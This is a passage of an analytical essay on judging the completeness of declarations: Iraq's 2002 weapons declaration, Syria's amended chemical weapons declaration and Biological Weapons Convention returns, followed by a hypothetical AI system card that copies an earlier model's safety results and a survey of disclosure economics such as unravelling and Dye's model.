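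Iraq also handed over an important document separately from the declaration, a record of the bombs it had used in its war with Iran. An UNSCOM inspector had found the document in a safe at Iraqi Air Force headquarters in 1998, but her Iraqi minders took it from her. Iraq had declared using 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, while the document put the number at 13,000.

If the document was right, Iraq had never dropped 6,500 of the bombs it had listed as used. They would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Blix had hoped that the document would help account for Iraq's weapons, but on 9 January he reported that it would not. In his *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, he warned against assuming that the 1,000 tonnes existed. The document might, for instance, have been incomplete.

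Iraq's account conflicted most clearly with other evidence on anthrax. Iraq said it had made 8,500 litres and destroyed all of it in 1991. UNSCOM had calculated that Iraq could have made about 24,000 litres, according to UN News' *Iraqi declaration leaves many questions unanswered, UN experts tell Security Council*. Capacity alone does not show how much Iraq produced, but Blix also had other information. In December, he spoke of "indications" that Iraq's account might be inaccurate. By late January, he had "strong indications" that Iraq had made more than it declared and had kept some after the date it claimed to have destroyed everything.

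Such conflicts were the exception. Blix told the Council that most issues remained open "simply because there is a lack of supporting evidence". These issues included the lost shells, 50 conventional warheads that Iraq said it had destroyed but nobody had recovered, and some missile engines that Iraq also said it had destroyed.

That distinction is easy to lose in a list of unresolved issues. Inspectors had reason to doubt Iraq's account of the anthrax because there was evidence against it. For most of the other items there was no such evidence, so calling them contradictions would have meant claiming evidence that did not exist, but it would also have been a mistake to accept them just because nobody had disproved them.

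Blix said that UNMOVIC could not confirm Iraq's claim to have no weapons and had no evidence to disprove it. In January, he rejected Iraq's argument that it deserved a presumption of innocence. A court may acquit someone accused of possessing illegal weapons for lack of evidence, but a country that has used such weapons has to give others some reason for confidence that they are gone. As evidence, he suggested budgets, letters of credit, transport notes and records of production or destruction, as well as interviews with people free from intimidation.

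### The Al Samoud missile

Iraq's most consequential disclosure was of a version of its Al Samoud missile with a diameter of 760 mm, up from 500 mm. The Al Samoud had exceeded the 150 km range limit in 13 test flights, once reaching 183 km.

Blix took the flight figures from a separate declaration that Iraq had to update every six months, though UNMOVIC later said both declarations reported the over-range tests. The JIC did not have the six-monthly declarations and had translated only parts of the main one. It found a claim that Iraq had flown one design 23 times, always below 150 km. The most useful number was therefore hard to find in the 12,000 pages, at least for British analysts short of time.

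The inspectors could also compare the design with earlier UNSCOM restrictions. In 1994, UNSCOM's chairman had told Iraq to keep the diameter of its missiles below 600 mm, and in 1997 he had forbidden it to use engines from certain anti-aircraft missiles in ballistic ones. Iraq now declared that it had imported missile engines, and inspectors confirmed that it had them. It had bought 380 in violation of UN sanctions, some as recently as 2002. Iraqi officials told inspectors that the engines were for the larger missile, the Al Samoud 2.

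On 27 January, Blix called the missile a possible "prima facie" case of a banned system. He also named another missile, the Al Fatah, which had flown 161 km. Iraqi officials said the finished versions of both would stay within the limit. Blix asked them to stop test flights but wanted a further technical review before reaching a conclusion.

UNMOVIC therefore convened a panel of experts in New York. According to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003), the experts came from China, France, Germany, Britain, Ukraine and the United States. Using Iraq's own data, they concluded unanimously that every version of the Al Samoud 2 could fly further than 150 km. They needed clearer data from Iraq to judge the Al Fatah, which was still under review when inspections ended.

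The panel also examined casting chambers, which Iraq needed to make solid-fuel rocket motors. UNSCOM had destroyed the chambers in the 1990s because Iraq built them for a banned missile, and Iraq declared that it had since restored them. The experts found that the chambers could still produce motors for missiles with ranges well above 150 km.

On 21 February, UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles and the chambers, starting by 1 March. Iraq had argued that the Al Samoud 2 was legal, but it complied. In his *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (2003), delivered on 7 March, Blix reported that Iraq had destroyed 34 missiles, a launcher, two warheads, five engines and both chambers. He described this as the first substantial disarmament in Iraq since the mid-1990s.

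Iraq's admission about the missile included figures that experts could test, so inspectors did not have to catch Iraq hiding it. The finding also depended on the experts' assessment, the earlier letters and on-site inspections.

Iraq lost the missiles and chambers after declaring them, which also gave it a reason to disclose less. The British annex had suggested in December that Iraq was vague about its facilities because it feared inspectors would destroy equipment it had bought illegally, even if the equipment was unrelated to banned weapons. That fear was a plausible motive for an incomplete declaration even if Iraq had no hidden chemical or biological weapons.

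### Follow-up on the unsupported claims

The inspectors made slower progress on the unsupported claims. In December, they asked Iraq to name everyone who had worked on its weapons programmes. Iraq had left many names out of the declaration, saying that it expected such a request. It then listed 393 people. Iraq's earlier declarations were again useful as a check, and Blix called the list inadequate because it left out even some of the people named in them.

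In February, Iraq sent a better list, of 83 people who it said had taken part in destroying its chemical weapons in 1991. Blix welcomed the list because the people on it might be able to supply the missing evidence. He reasoned that if Iraq knew in such detail who had taken part, it surely had records of the quantities. But witnesses were reluctant to speak without an Iraqi official or a tape recorder in the room. By 7 March, inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews, and ten had accepted on UNMOVIC's terms, seven of them in the previous week.

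Inspectors could also test Iraq's claims against physical evidence. Iraq said it had destroyed aerial bombs filled with biological agents at Al Aziziya, a site that inspectors had considered too dangerous to investigate fully. The IAEA reported that Iraq began digging there on 19 February. By 7 March, it had unearthed eight complete bombs and fragments of others. Blix said the excavation might, at best, establish how many bombs Iraq had destroyed at the site. To know whether any were left, inspectors would also need to know how many Iraq had made.

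He was more sceptical about an Iraqi proposal to measure the anthrax it said it had poured into the ground. Even if the technology worked, people could interpret the results differently, and someone would still have to find out how much Iraq had produced. Iraq also kept sending papers about anthrax, nerve agents and missiles, many of which restated what it had already declared.

Inspectors looked beyond the declaration. In January, they found 12 empty chemical warheads in a fairly new bunker. Iraq said it had overlooked them since 1991. Blix accepted that this could be true but said they might also be part of a larger stock, since several thousand chemical rockets were unaccounted for. According to UN News' *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'*, inspectors also found about 3,000 pages of documents, mostly about enriching uranium with lasers, in a scientist's home after Iraq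 had claimed to have no more papers.

Other results favoured Iraq. By the end of February, UNMOVIC had carried out more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites without finding any stockpiles. It had collected over 300 chemical and biological samples, and those it had screened were consistent with Iraq's declarations.

On 7 March, Blix estimated that the main remaining questions would take months to resolve, even with an active effort from Iraq. But the inspectors left on 18 March and the invasion began the next day, as Blix recalled in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (2003).

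### British and American readings of the same text

The JIC discussed the declaration the day before Blix's first briefing. Like Blix, it concluded in its paper that most of the information was old and that Iraq had not answered the questions from 1999. Defence intelligence staff were harsher in an attached analysis, calling the declaration "neither current, accurate, nor complete".

Like Blix, the British analysts compared the declaration with Iraq's earlier declarations and UNSCOM's open questions. They also compared it with the British government's dossier of September 2002, which stated that Iraq had usable chemical and biological weapons and was still working on nuclear ones. Assuming the dossier was right, Iraq's failure to mention mobile biological factories or attempts to buy uranium in Africa was a serious defect, but Iraq might have had nothing to mention if the dossier was wrong.

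Some of the British criticisms did not depend on the dossier. For example, UNSCOM had monitored several sites because they could serve both civilian and military purposes, and Iraq left these out of the declaration. The analysts judged the declaration's description of the nuclear programme before 1991 largely accurate and thought it gave IAEA inspectors material to check in the field. But the JIC concluded that nothing new in the declaration changed Britain's assessment of Iraq's weapons.

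The American government reacted more strongly in public. Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, called the declaration "a catalogue of recycled information and flagrant omissions", according to PBS NewsHour's *Chief Inspector Says Gaps Remain in Iraq Weapons Report* (2002). He said the omissions put Iraq in further "material breach" of its obligations, Resolution 1441's term for violations that could have serious consequences. Jack Straw, the British Foreign Secretary, also saw obvious omissions, but said Iraq would have to obstruct the inspectors before anyone could find it in material breach.

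Other governments read the declaration differently. RFE/RL (2002), an American-funded broadcaster, reported that the French ambassador to the UN thought it left doubts about Iraq's activities since 1998. His Russian counterpart said he had heard many allegations about Iraqi weapons programmes but had never seen any evidence, and he wanted the inspectors to find out whether the allegations were true. In Baghdad, Amir al-Saadi, a scientific adviser to Saddam Hussein, said that only politicians, and no reputable weapons experts, had criticised the declaration, a claim that was hard to maintain once Blix had briefed the Council.

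Others soon used Blix's questions in the argument over Iraq. A list reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, repeated the question "where is the evidence" for one subject after another. It cited Blix on the mustard shells and growth media, then used the same question for mobile biological facilities "that we know Iraq has developed". Inspectors had documented the gaps in Iraq's accounts of the shells and growth media, but the mobile facilities were an intelligence claim they had not confirmed. The shared format made all three look alike.

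### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the United States and its allies sent the Iraq Survey Group to look for the weapons. In October 2003, the group reported that it had found no stocks but could not yet say definitively whether any existed.

Its main report followed a year later, under Duelfer. In the chapter *Regime Strategic Intent*, the group concluded that Saddam had wanted to rebuild Iraq's weapons capability once sanctions ended, but that this capability "was essentially destroyed in 1991". This finding is about a capability, and "essentially" allows for some exceptions.

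Duelfer was more direct about stockpiles in his Senate testimony. RFE/RL quoted him as saying that he could not definitively answer some questions about retained stocks, but "it's my judgment that retained stocks do not exist". The Arms Control Association noted that he reached this view despite occasional finds of chemical munitions from before 1991. In his report, he also warned that where the group had found no evidence of something, it might be more accurate to say that "we recognized no evidence".

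On this account, Iraq's central claim in December 2002 was largely true, although its declaration was incomplete and not wholly accurate. Iraq had failed to declare the old warheads and had removed the growth-media table. The Survey Group's key findings also describe designs for three ballistic missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 km, though none had gone into production.

Blix had said that some of the anthrax might still exist, and he had stronger grounds for suspicion about the anthrax than about most other issues. If Duelfer's judgement was right, none was left in any stockpile, though Iraq may once have made more than it declared.

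Former officials told the group that Iraq had destroyed its remaining chemical stocks in 1991 "without records", according to *The search for WMD*, part of Britain's official Iraq Inquiry. That may be why Iraq did not produce the evidence. If their account is true, some of the documents Blix asked for had never existed, and he was wrong to infer, however sensibly, that a government with lists of witnesses must also have lists of quantities. The officials were prisoners who feared prosecution, so their word is not conclusive. But their account fits the group's view that Saddam wanted sanctions lifted while giving up as little expertise, privacy and prestige as he could.

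Inspectors could not tell from the declaration whether Iraq still had banned weapons. Iraq could have submitted the same 12,000 pages whether it had destroyed its weapons without keeping records or had kept some weapons and hidden the records. In Zhao's terms, Iraq's claim to have no banned weapons was undecidable on that evidence. Three months of inspections then made the claim somewhat more likely, because stockpiles at any of the 350 sites inspected would probably have left signs, but the inspections could not rule out stockpiles elsewhere. The Survey Group could reach a firmer conclusion only because the government had fallen, its leaders were in custody and its files were open to searchers. Even then, Duelfer would not entirely rule out leftover stocks.

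## Declarations amended or repeated year after year

Iraq submitted its recycled declaration under threat of war, and inspectors had just over three months to examine it. Inspectors have spent years on other declarations. Syria amended its 2013 chemical weapons declaration 20 times under Bashar al-Assad and still left out facilities and munitions. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a government can file much the same return every year by ticking boxes marked "nothing new to declare".

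Neither amending a declaration nor repeating it year after year proves bad faith, because an honest government also corrects mistakes and files the same return when nothing has changed. The inspector therefore has to find out how each correction came about and whether what a repeated return describes could have stayed the same.

### Syria's declaration under Assad

Until 2013, Syria denied having any chemical weapons programme, even to a committee of the UN Security Council. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that September, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, and under threat of American air strikes. Members must declare their chemical weapons, and where they make and store them, to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its inspectors check the declaration and verify that the weapons are destroyed.

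Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, a third more than outsiders had assumed, according to The Trench's *Syria's CW declaration*. By September 2014, a joint OPCW and UN mission had taken all the weapons on the original list abroad to be destroyed. The OPCW has also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared.

The OPCW soon doubted that Syria's declaration was complete, even though it listed more than expected, which can look like candour. In 2014, the OPCW's Declaration Assessment Team began questioning Syria, and the questions eventually amounted to 26 "outstanding issues".

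Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, described two main concerns in his *Statement by the Director-General to the Sixty-Sixth Meeting of the Executive Council* (2024). Syria might have large amounts of chemical weapons that it had never declared, and inspectors could not verify what had happened to others that it had declared. The first concern is about completeness and the second is mostly about correctness. Syria also seems to have misdescribed at least one site it declared. In 2020, the OPCW reported evidence that a plant Syria had listed as never used had produced nerve agent or loaded it into weapons.

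By December 2024, international investigators had attributed nine chemical attacks to Syria's armed forces, some of them years after Syria had supposedly given up its weapons. Arias reasoned that "chemical weapons can only be used if they are possessed", so Syria could not have declared and destroyed everything. His argument is strongest for sarin, which has no ordinary use. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical, so a chlorine attack proves that someone had a weapon at the time but is weak evidence of what Syria was hiding in 2013.

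In July 2020, the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the chemical weapons used in three attacks in 2017, declare any other chemical weapons it still had, and resolve the outstanding issues. Syria did none of this. The following April, the convention's members suspended its voting rights, the first time they had done this to a member.

Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) counted 17 amendments by September 2021 and attributed them to discoveries by investigators. Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025) put the total under Assad at 20, yet the OPCW had resolved only seven of the 26 issues. One amendment could bear on several issues or on none, so the two counts are not directly comparable, but together they show that frequent amendment is a poor measure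 of progress.

Syria also denied one of the assessment team's lead experts access, and the OPCW was unable to arrange a 25th round of consultations. Since 2019, the OPCW had been giving Syria a list of the declarations and documents it still wanted. In November 2022, the OPCW was still waiting for them, according to Global Issues' *‘Gaps, inconsistencies and discrepancies’ continue over Syria’s chemical weapons stance* (2022).

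Throughout, the OPCW repeated that the declaration could not be considered "accurate and complete". Russia, Assad's ally, blamed the OPCW for the delay. Inspectors had found dozens of concealed elements of the programme by September 2026, but The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) reports that Russia's UN ambassador was still accusing the organisation's staff that month of dragging out the process to find "so-called concealed elements".

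### What Syria has disclosed since Assad

Assad's government fell in December 2024, and OPCW teams began visiting sites the following March. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), a monthly report published in May, reports 26 declared locations and more than 100 others that may have been involved in chemical weapons work. By then, inspectors had visited over 20 locations and interviewed former weapons experts. They thought at least four of the locations visited might be ones Syria should have declared.

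The new authorities also handed over documents, including 34 sealed boxes in January 2026. By October, they said they had submitted more than 100,000 documents. Syria's monthly reports to the OPCW described an army investigation into the disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders from a site in the Aleppo area.

Inspectors made their largest discovery in May 2026, when they found aerial bombs, rockets, chemicals and thousands of pages of documents at several undeclared sites near the coast and in central Syria. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Abdulghany, in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, writes that the teams found more than 70 munitions, as well as ingredients for sarin.

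On 15 June, Syria amended its declaration. The foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, later said the amendment added a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions that Assad's government had concealed. In August, the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first such destruction on Syrian soil since 2014.

The declaration is still unfinished. Abdulghany points out in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that 19 of the 26 issues remained open when the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights on 9 July. The 2021 suspension was meant to last until Syria had done everything the Council demanded in 2020, but in November 2025 the members let the Council consider progress instead. In early November 2026, another OPCW team identified what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to Syria's state news agency, SANA.

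The OPCW described Syria's declaration in almost the same words in December 2024 and May 2026. By the first date, the government responsible for the declaration had spent 11 years resisting questions. By the second, a new government was helping inspectors search, but it had inherited the declaration and may not have known what was missing. Al-Shaibani said that Assad's officials had hidden or destroyed records, and that mines and damage made some sites hard to inspect. An inspector who judges only the text would treat the two governments alike.

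That is presumably why the OPCW is no longer just working through the old list. In March 2026, it reported that it had begun reassessing the whole programme, including a complete inventory of sites, equipment and munitions (OPCW, 2026). After 20 amendments, starting again from the physical evidence seems more sensible than continuing to amend the declaration.

### Volunteered and extracted corrections

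A *volunteered correction* is one the inspected party makes before inspectors find the gap or ask about it, and an *extracted correction* is one it makes afterward. Both make the declaration more accurate, but only a volunteered correction gives inspectors much reason to think the party is looking for its own omissions.

The first thing to check about an amendment is its timing. If most of Assad's amendments followed discoveries by investigators, as Al-Bab says, they mainly showed that Syria would admit what it could no longer deny, and they gave little reassurance about anything investigators had not yet found.

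The June 2026 amendment is harder to classify. Al-Shaibani said that Syria "took the initiative", according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. But the OPCW had reported the bombs and rockets three weeks before the amendment, and inspectors may well have already visited some of the three facilities that Syria added. Judging by timing alone, much of the correction was extracted, but the government had volunteered the help that made the discoveries possible. It let the inspectors in and gave them boxes of papers whose contents the inspectors could not have known. The OPCW had asked for all relevant documents in December 2025, but a government that wanted to obstruct such a broad request could easily have handed over a few harmless files.

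The new government also had less to lose by disclosing weapons. Every hidden bomb it revealed was further proof that Assad had lied, and cooperation helped Syria regain its vote. The same disclosure from Assad would have been stronger evidence of a change of heart, because it would have incriminated him.

A detailed correction is stronger evidence of candour than a vague one because it is easier to prove wrong. A government that says "We have found some remnants of the former programme" commits itself to almost nothing. If it names a warehouse and says there are 42 bombs inside, inspectors can go there and count them. Detail is weaker evidence if the inspectors supplied it in their own questions.

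The most useful test is whether a correction reveals more than inspectors already knew. Inspectors can prepare for this test by keeping a dated list of their findings and asking about only some of them.

Suppose inspectors have independently discovered ten undeclared sites, and they ask the government about four without mentioning the other six. If the government's next amendment lists exactly those four, it has probably disclosed only what it was asked about. If the amendment lists those four, three of the six the inspectors didn't mention, and five they didn't know about, the government has disclosed much more than they asked about.

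The second amendment also allows a rough estimate of what is still missing. The government listed three of the six sites that the inspectors were keeping quiet about, or half. If it also listed half of the sites unknown to the inspectors, the five it named imply a total of ten, with five still missing:

> 5 ÷ (3 ÷ 6) = 10

Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches. The method assumes that the sites inspectors discover are no more likely than others to appear in the amendment. A dishonest government would break this assumption by admitting the sites it expected inspectors to find and omitting its best-hidden ones. The true number of missing sites would then be higher than five, so inspectors should treat the estimate only as a reason to keep searching. The estimate could also be badly wrong by chance because the numbers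 are so small.

When inspectors hold questions back, they may withhold information that an honest government needs to find sites it has lost track of. Syria's new authorities probably need such information. The method suits inspectors who doubt a government's honesty more than its knowledge.

### Returns under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans biological and toxin weapons but has no counterpart to the OPCW. In 1986, its members agreed to exchange information every year through confidence-building measures. They expanded the exchange in 1991 and revised the forms in 2011. Returns are due by 15 April and cover the previous calendar year.

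The forms deal with subjects that change at very different rates, so an unchanged answer is more suspicious on some than on others.

| Form | What a state reports | Could the answer stay the same for ten years? |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Laboratories with the highest level of containment | Yes, if the country has none or builds no new ones |
| A, part 2 | Biological defence programmes, including their funding and facilities | Only if it has none, since budgets and projects change |
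| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease | An empty form could be true for years, but not after a well-documented unusual outbreak |
| C | Policy on publishing biological research | Easily |
| E | Relevant laws and regulations | Yes, and anyone can compare the answer with the published laws |
| F | Offensive and defensive programmes since 1946 | Yes, if the first answer was complete |
| G | Factories that make human vaccines | Perhaps, but news of a factory opening or closing would disprove it |

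There is no form D, because members dropped it in 2011.

A state with little to report can use a cover sheet instead of filling in every form. "Nothing to declare" means the state has nothing of the kind a form covers, such as a biological defence programme. "Nothing new to declare" means its last full answer still holds, and the state is supposed to enter the year of that answer.

The second box can mislead a reader even when the state ticks it truthfully. Suppose a state omitted a vaccine factory from its 2016 return, and the factory has operated unchanged ever since. Ten later returns marked "nothing new" would be true in the narrow sense that nothing has changed, but the factory would still be missing. Those returns add no evidence that the 2016 return was complete, so a reader has to check the 2016 return itself.

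The Soviet Union filed returns in the late 1980s while secretly running a huge biological weapons programme. Russia acknowledged the programme on form F of its 1992 return, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and a senior scientist who defected in 1989 had told Britain about it. The correction was therefore partly forced, and like Syria's, it followed a change of government. Since then, the US State Department has complained in its compliance reports that Russia's annual returns do not show whether it destroyed everything from the old programme or converted it to peaceful uses. Russia denies breaking the convention. Repeating its answer on form F does not settle the dispute, because the United States is questioning the original answer.

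For most of the system's history, fewer than half of its member states filed a return in any given year. Participation passed half only in the early 2020s, when the system had nearly 190 members. Filing is a political commitment, and a state that misses the deadline faces no penalty.

Nobody has the job of checking the returns. Members spent more than six years negotiating a verification protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would be unlikely to catch cheats and could expose defence and commercial secrets. Verification is difficult in biology because a laboratory can use the same equipment to make vaccines or weapons, and can quickly grow a large stock of bacteria from a small one. In 2006, the members created a small Implementation Support Unit, which collects and circulates the returns but has no mandate to judge them. In 2022, they set up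 a working group to consider verification again, among other subjects.

When a state repeats last year's return, the answer may still be true, an official may have copied it without asking the laboratories, or the official may have known it was out of date. Telling these apart requires comparing the return with outside evidence and then asking the state a specific question. For example, if its scientists had published research from a defence laboratory missing from form A, a careless official might add the laboratory within weeks and explain the mistake, while an evasive one might dispute that the laboratory counted. Other members can request consultations or complain to the Security Council, but these are serious diplomatic steps, and a government is unlikely to take them because another country gave the same answer ten years in a row.

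### A safety section with the name changed

Suppose that the developer of Heron 2 releases a new model, Heron 3, and that its system card contains this passage:

> Heron 3 answered 88 of 200 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments, below the 120 we treat as a cause for concern. Outside testers spent 300 hours trying to get past its safeguards. We judge that it would give a novice little help in making a biological weapon.

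The passage is identical to the one in Heron 2's system card, apart from the name.

As with the biological forms, an inspector should first ask which parts could have stayed the same. The threshold of 120 is a policy, and the developer may have good reason to keep it. The 88 correct answers and 300 hours of testing come from Heron 2. For the repeated passage to be true, another round of testing would have to have taken 300 hours and produced 88 correct answers again. The final judgement depends on these two figures.

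A matching score could be a coincidence. If Heron 3 had a 44% chance of answering each of the 200 questions correctly, independently of the others, its chance of getting exactly 88 right would be about 6%. If the system card repeated the scores from three tests of this size, each near the middle of the scale, the chance of all three matching by coincidence would be roughly 1 in 5,000. The chance would be higher if the models are closely related, because they would tend to get the same questions right. The inspector can conclude that the developer either copied the results or released a model very similar to the last one.

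The repetition may be innocent. Heron 3 might be Heron 2 with a friendlier tone, and the old results might still be a fair guide. An employee might have pasted in the old section as a placeholder and forgotten to replace it. Or the developer might have run the new tests, disliked the results and kept the old ones. The passage would be the same in all three cases, so the inspector cannot tell them apart by reading it more closely.

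The inspector should ask for the date of each test, the exact build tested and the model's answers to the 200 questions. A careless developer that did test Heron 3 could probably supply these within a day or two. A developer that cannot supply them has no support for its claim about Heron 3, whatever its motive.

The inspector would learn more from how the developer corrects the section. Suppose that two days after release, before anyone has complained, the developer reports that Heron 3 actually answered 131 questions correctly, above the developer's own threshold. It adds that the outside testers never saw the new model. This correction should make the inspector more confident in the rest of the system card, because the developer volunteered it even though it was damaging, and it is specific enough to check.

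An outside laboratory might test Heron 3 first and publish the score of 131. The next day, the developer might change 88 to 131 and leave everything else alone. The new figure would be right, but the laboratory had already established it. The inspector would have learned that the developer will correct a number once someone else has published it, and should ask about the 300 hours and every other result that matches the old system card.

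A third developer might also wait for the laboratory's report before making the virology correction, but then admit that the outside testing never took place and that Heron 3 did better on a cybersecurity test nobody had asked about. The developer made the virology correction only because of the report but volunteered the other two, so the inspector should judge it separately from them.

The developer could have avoided most of this by labelling the old results "Heron 2 results, tested in March; we have not retested Heron 3." Similarly, the biological weapons returns include a field for the year of the last full answer. The inspector would still not know the extent of Heron 3's virology knowledge, but would see on first reading that nobody had tested it.

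## What an omission tells the inspector

Heron 3's developer could have left virology out of the system card. An inspector would then have had no copied figure to notice and no claim to test. The developer might never have run the tests, or it might have run them and withheld the results, either because the results could help someone make a weapon or because the model did alarmingly well.

The more often honest developers leave out the same thing, the less suspicious the inspector should be. Economists have studied this problem for decades, usually in markets where sellers know more than buyers. Their best-known early result is that a seller gains nothing by withholding information. Inspectors can rarely rely on the assumptions behind this result, but knowing how it fails helps them interpret an omission.

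### The unravelling argument

Suppose five developers have run the same safety test, scored from 0 to 100, and their models got 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. (The figures in this section's examples are invented.) Nobody has published a score, so customers assume the average, 50, for every model. The developers with 90 and 70 would look better if they published, so they do. Customers now assume 30, the average of the other three, for each remaining model, so the developer with 50 publishes. The last two average 20, so the developer with 30 publishes too. The fifth developer can stay silent, but customers can now work out that its score is 10. Economists call this *unravelling*.

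*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) showed that even a single seller can be led to disclose everything. Its example is a box that might hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes the box is empty. If the seller says it holds at least six, the buyer concludes it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Buyers assume the worst consistent with the seller's statement, so the seller does best to tell the whole truth.

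The same reasoning applies to partial disclosures. If a developer reports only that Heron 3 answered "fewer than 120" virology questions correctly, an inspector following Grossman would assume it answered 119 correctly.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can withhold any of them but cannot misreport them. The proof starts from a comparison that holds for every product:

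> expected quality, given all the data ≤ expected quality, given what the salesman reports

A salesman would show the full data if it would impress the buyer more than his report, so the buyer's estimate of a product from the full data is never higher than the estimate from the report. Rational buyers are right on average, so the two estimates have the same average across all products. They must therefore be equal for each product, and no salesman gains by withholding. Milgrom describes the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism".

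Grossman asked what a law requiring disclosure would add to a law against lying. He found that it would add nothing under certain assumptions, which he illustrated with a seller of boxed apples. The seller can make statements about the box for free, and buyers can check them afterwards for free. Buyers also know that the seller knows how many apples are in the box, and they consider what the seller would otherwise have said.

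Milgrom points out that his version assumes even more, because his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Inspectors cannot simply copy the buyer's scepticism, because this check, which arms control calls verifying completeness, is the part of the job they find hardest.

### When nobody knows whether the information exists

A developer that has never tested its model for virology skills has no score to publish, and usually can't prove that it has none. A developer with a bad score can therefore withhold it and pass for one that never ran the test.

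Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used this kind of reasoning to explain why managers withhold information that is not a trade secret. Jung and Kwon developed the model in 1988, and Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, restate its central equation. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a share *q* of developers has never run the test, the equation becomes:

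> *q*(½ − *t*) = (1 − *q*)*t*²/2, which gives *t* = √*q* ÷ (1 + √*q*)

Here *t* is the score below which developers that did run the test stay silent. A developer scoring exactly *t* does equally well by publishing and by being lumped in with everyone who said nothing. On a scale of 0 to 100, the results are:

| Developers that never ran the test | Tested developers stay silent if they score below |
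|---|---|
| 50% | 41 |
| 10% | 24 |
| 1% | 9 |

Even when only one developer in a hundred is untested, about one in eleven of the tested developers can hide a bad score.

Testimony is also hard to interpret when listeners don't know how much the speaker knows. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* discusses Alberto Gonzales, a former US Attorney General, whose listeners knew neither the facts nor how many of them he knew. His motives were still unclear ten years later. UN inspectors had a similar problem with Iraq's missing destruction records, which may never have existed.

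An inspector can reduce the doubt by first establishing whether the information exists. In Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, the threshold below which a firm stays silent falls as investors become more likely to know whether it has received information. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, notes that managers learn about their firms by reading and drafting budgets. Budgets are documents that someone can ask for, and a test of an AI model likewise leaves logs, computing bills and internal reviews. Asking for the computing bill may be more useful than asking for the score, because a bill for a virology test is hard to reconcile with a claim that nobody ran the test.

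A developer can also choose not to test, so that it really has no result to disclose. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) cites an early model of this by Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in which the sender (here, the developer) chooses between a fully informative test and an uninformative one. If a rule requires developers to publish any results they have but doesn't require them to run the tests, a developer that fears a bad result has a reason not to test. An inspector should therefore ask whether a missing test was run and why it is missing.

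Sometimes developers leave out results because readers can take in only so many. Milgrom considers a buyer who can absorb only a few pieces of data, and finds that the salesman reports the most favourable ones. If a developer has 12 results and room to report five, readers should assume that the other seven are no better than the worst of those five. Readers can make even this modest inference only if they know there were 12 results.

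### When disclosure is costly or proves too little

Publishing a virology test in full could reveal questions that help someone build a weapon, and publishing how a model was trained could help competitors. In a model that Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) introduced, a party that disclosure would harm stays silent unless its news is good enough to outweigh the harm.

Suppose all developers have run the safety test, their scores are again spread evenly from 0 to 100, and publishing a score hurts a developer as much as losing 10 points. Developers who score below 20 then stay silent. A developer with exactly 20 would do equally well either way, because publishing would leave it with the equivalent of 10, which is the average score of the silent group. Customers can still infer that a silent developer scored low, but they can no longer tell a 5 from a 15.

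Companies have more reason to withhold some results than others. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on what they disclose, points out that good capability results help sell a model, while disclosing risks could increase a company's legal liability. A missing coding score is therefore more suspicious than a missing risk assessment, at least if both tests are routine.

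Bertomeu and colleagues model both secrecy and ignorance as a disclosure cost that only the informed party knows. If the cost is the same for everyone, their model reduces to the one above. If the cost is either zero or infinite, their model becomes Dye's, with an infinite cost representing a firm that has nothing to disclose. Their model suits an inspector who sees a blank and cannot tell whether the developer was unable or unwilling to fill it.

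They also show that every firm may disclose even when disclosure is costly, contrary to common belief. If very bad outcomes are common enough, being grouped with the silent firms is so damaging that every firm may prefer to pay the cost.

Data on companies' earnings forecasts contain many negative surprises, which older models of disclosure would rule out. Estimates from the same data suggest that disclosure costs are high on average and differ widely between firms. On that evidence, a firm that publishes one bad result is not necessarily hiding a worse one, because its disclosure costs may just be low.

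Unravelling can also fail at the first step if the best-placed party cannot prove its position. *Covert learning and disclosure* notes that the argument breaks down when some senders have no evidence that would distinguish them from everyone else. This is a serious problem for claims that a model lacks a dangerous skill. Since a low score may only reflect poor elicitation, the developer of a truly harmless model may have no better evidence than a developer that did not try hard to elicit the skill. If publishing that evidence would not set the developer apart, an inspector can infer little from its silence.

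According to *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022), full unravelling may fail when the receiver, here the inspector, has only a few options. Suppose the inspector will approve any model that answers fewer than 120 virology questions. A developer whose model answered 60 gains nothing by giving the exact number, so "fewer than 120" no longer implies 119. Grossman's harsh reading applies only if a better figure would have benefited the developer.

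### How people read silence in an experiment

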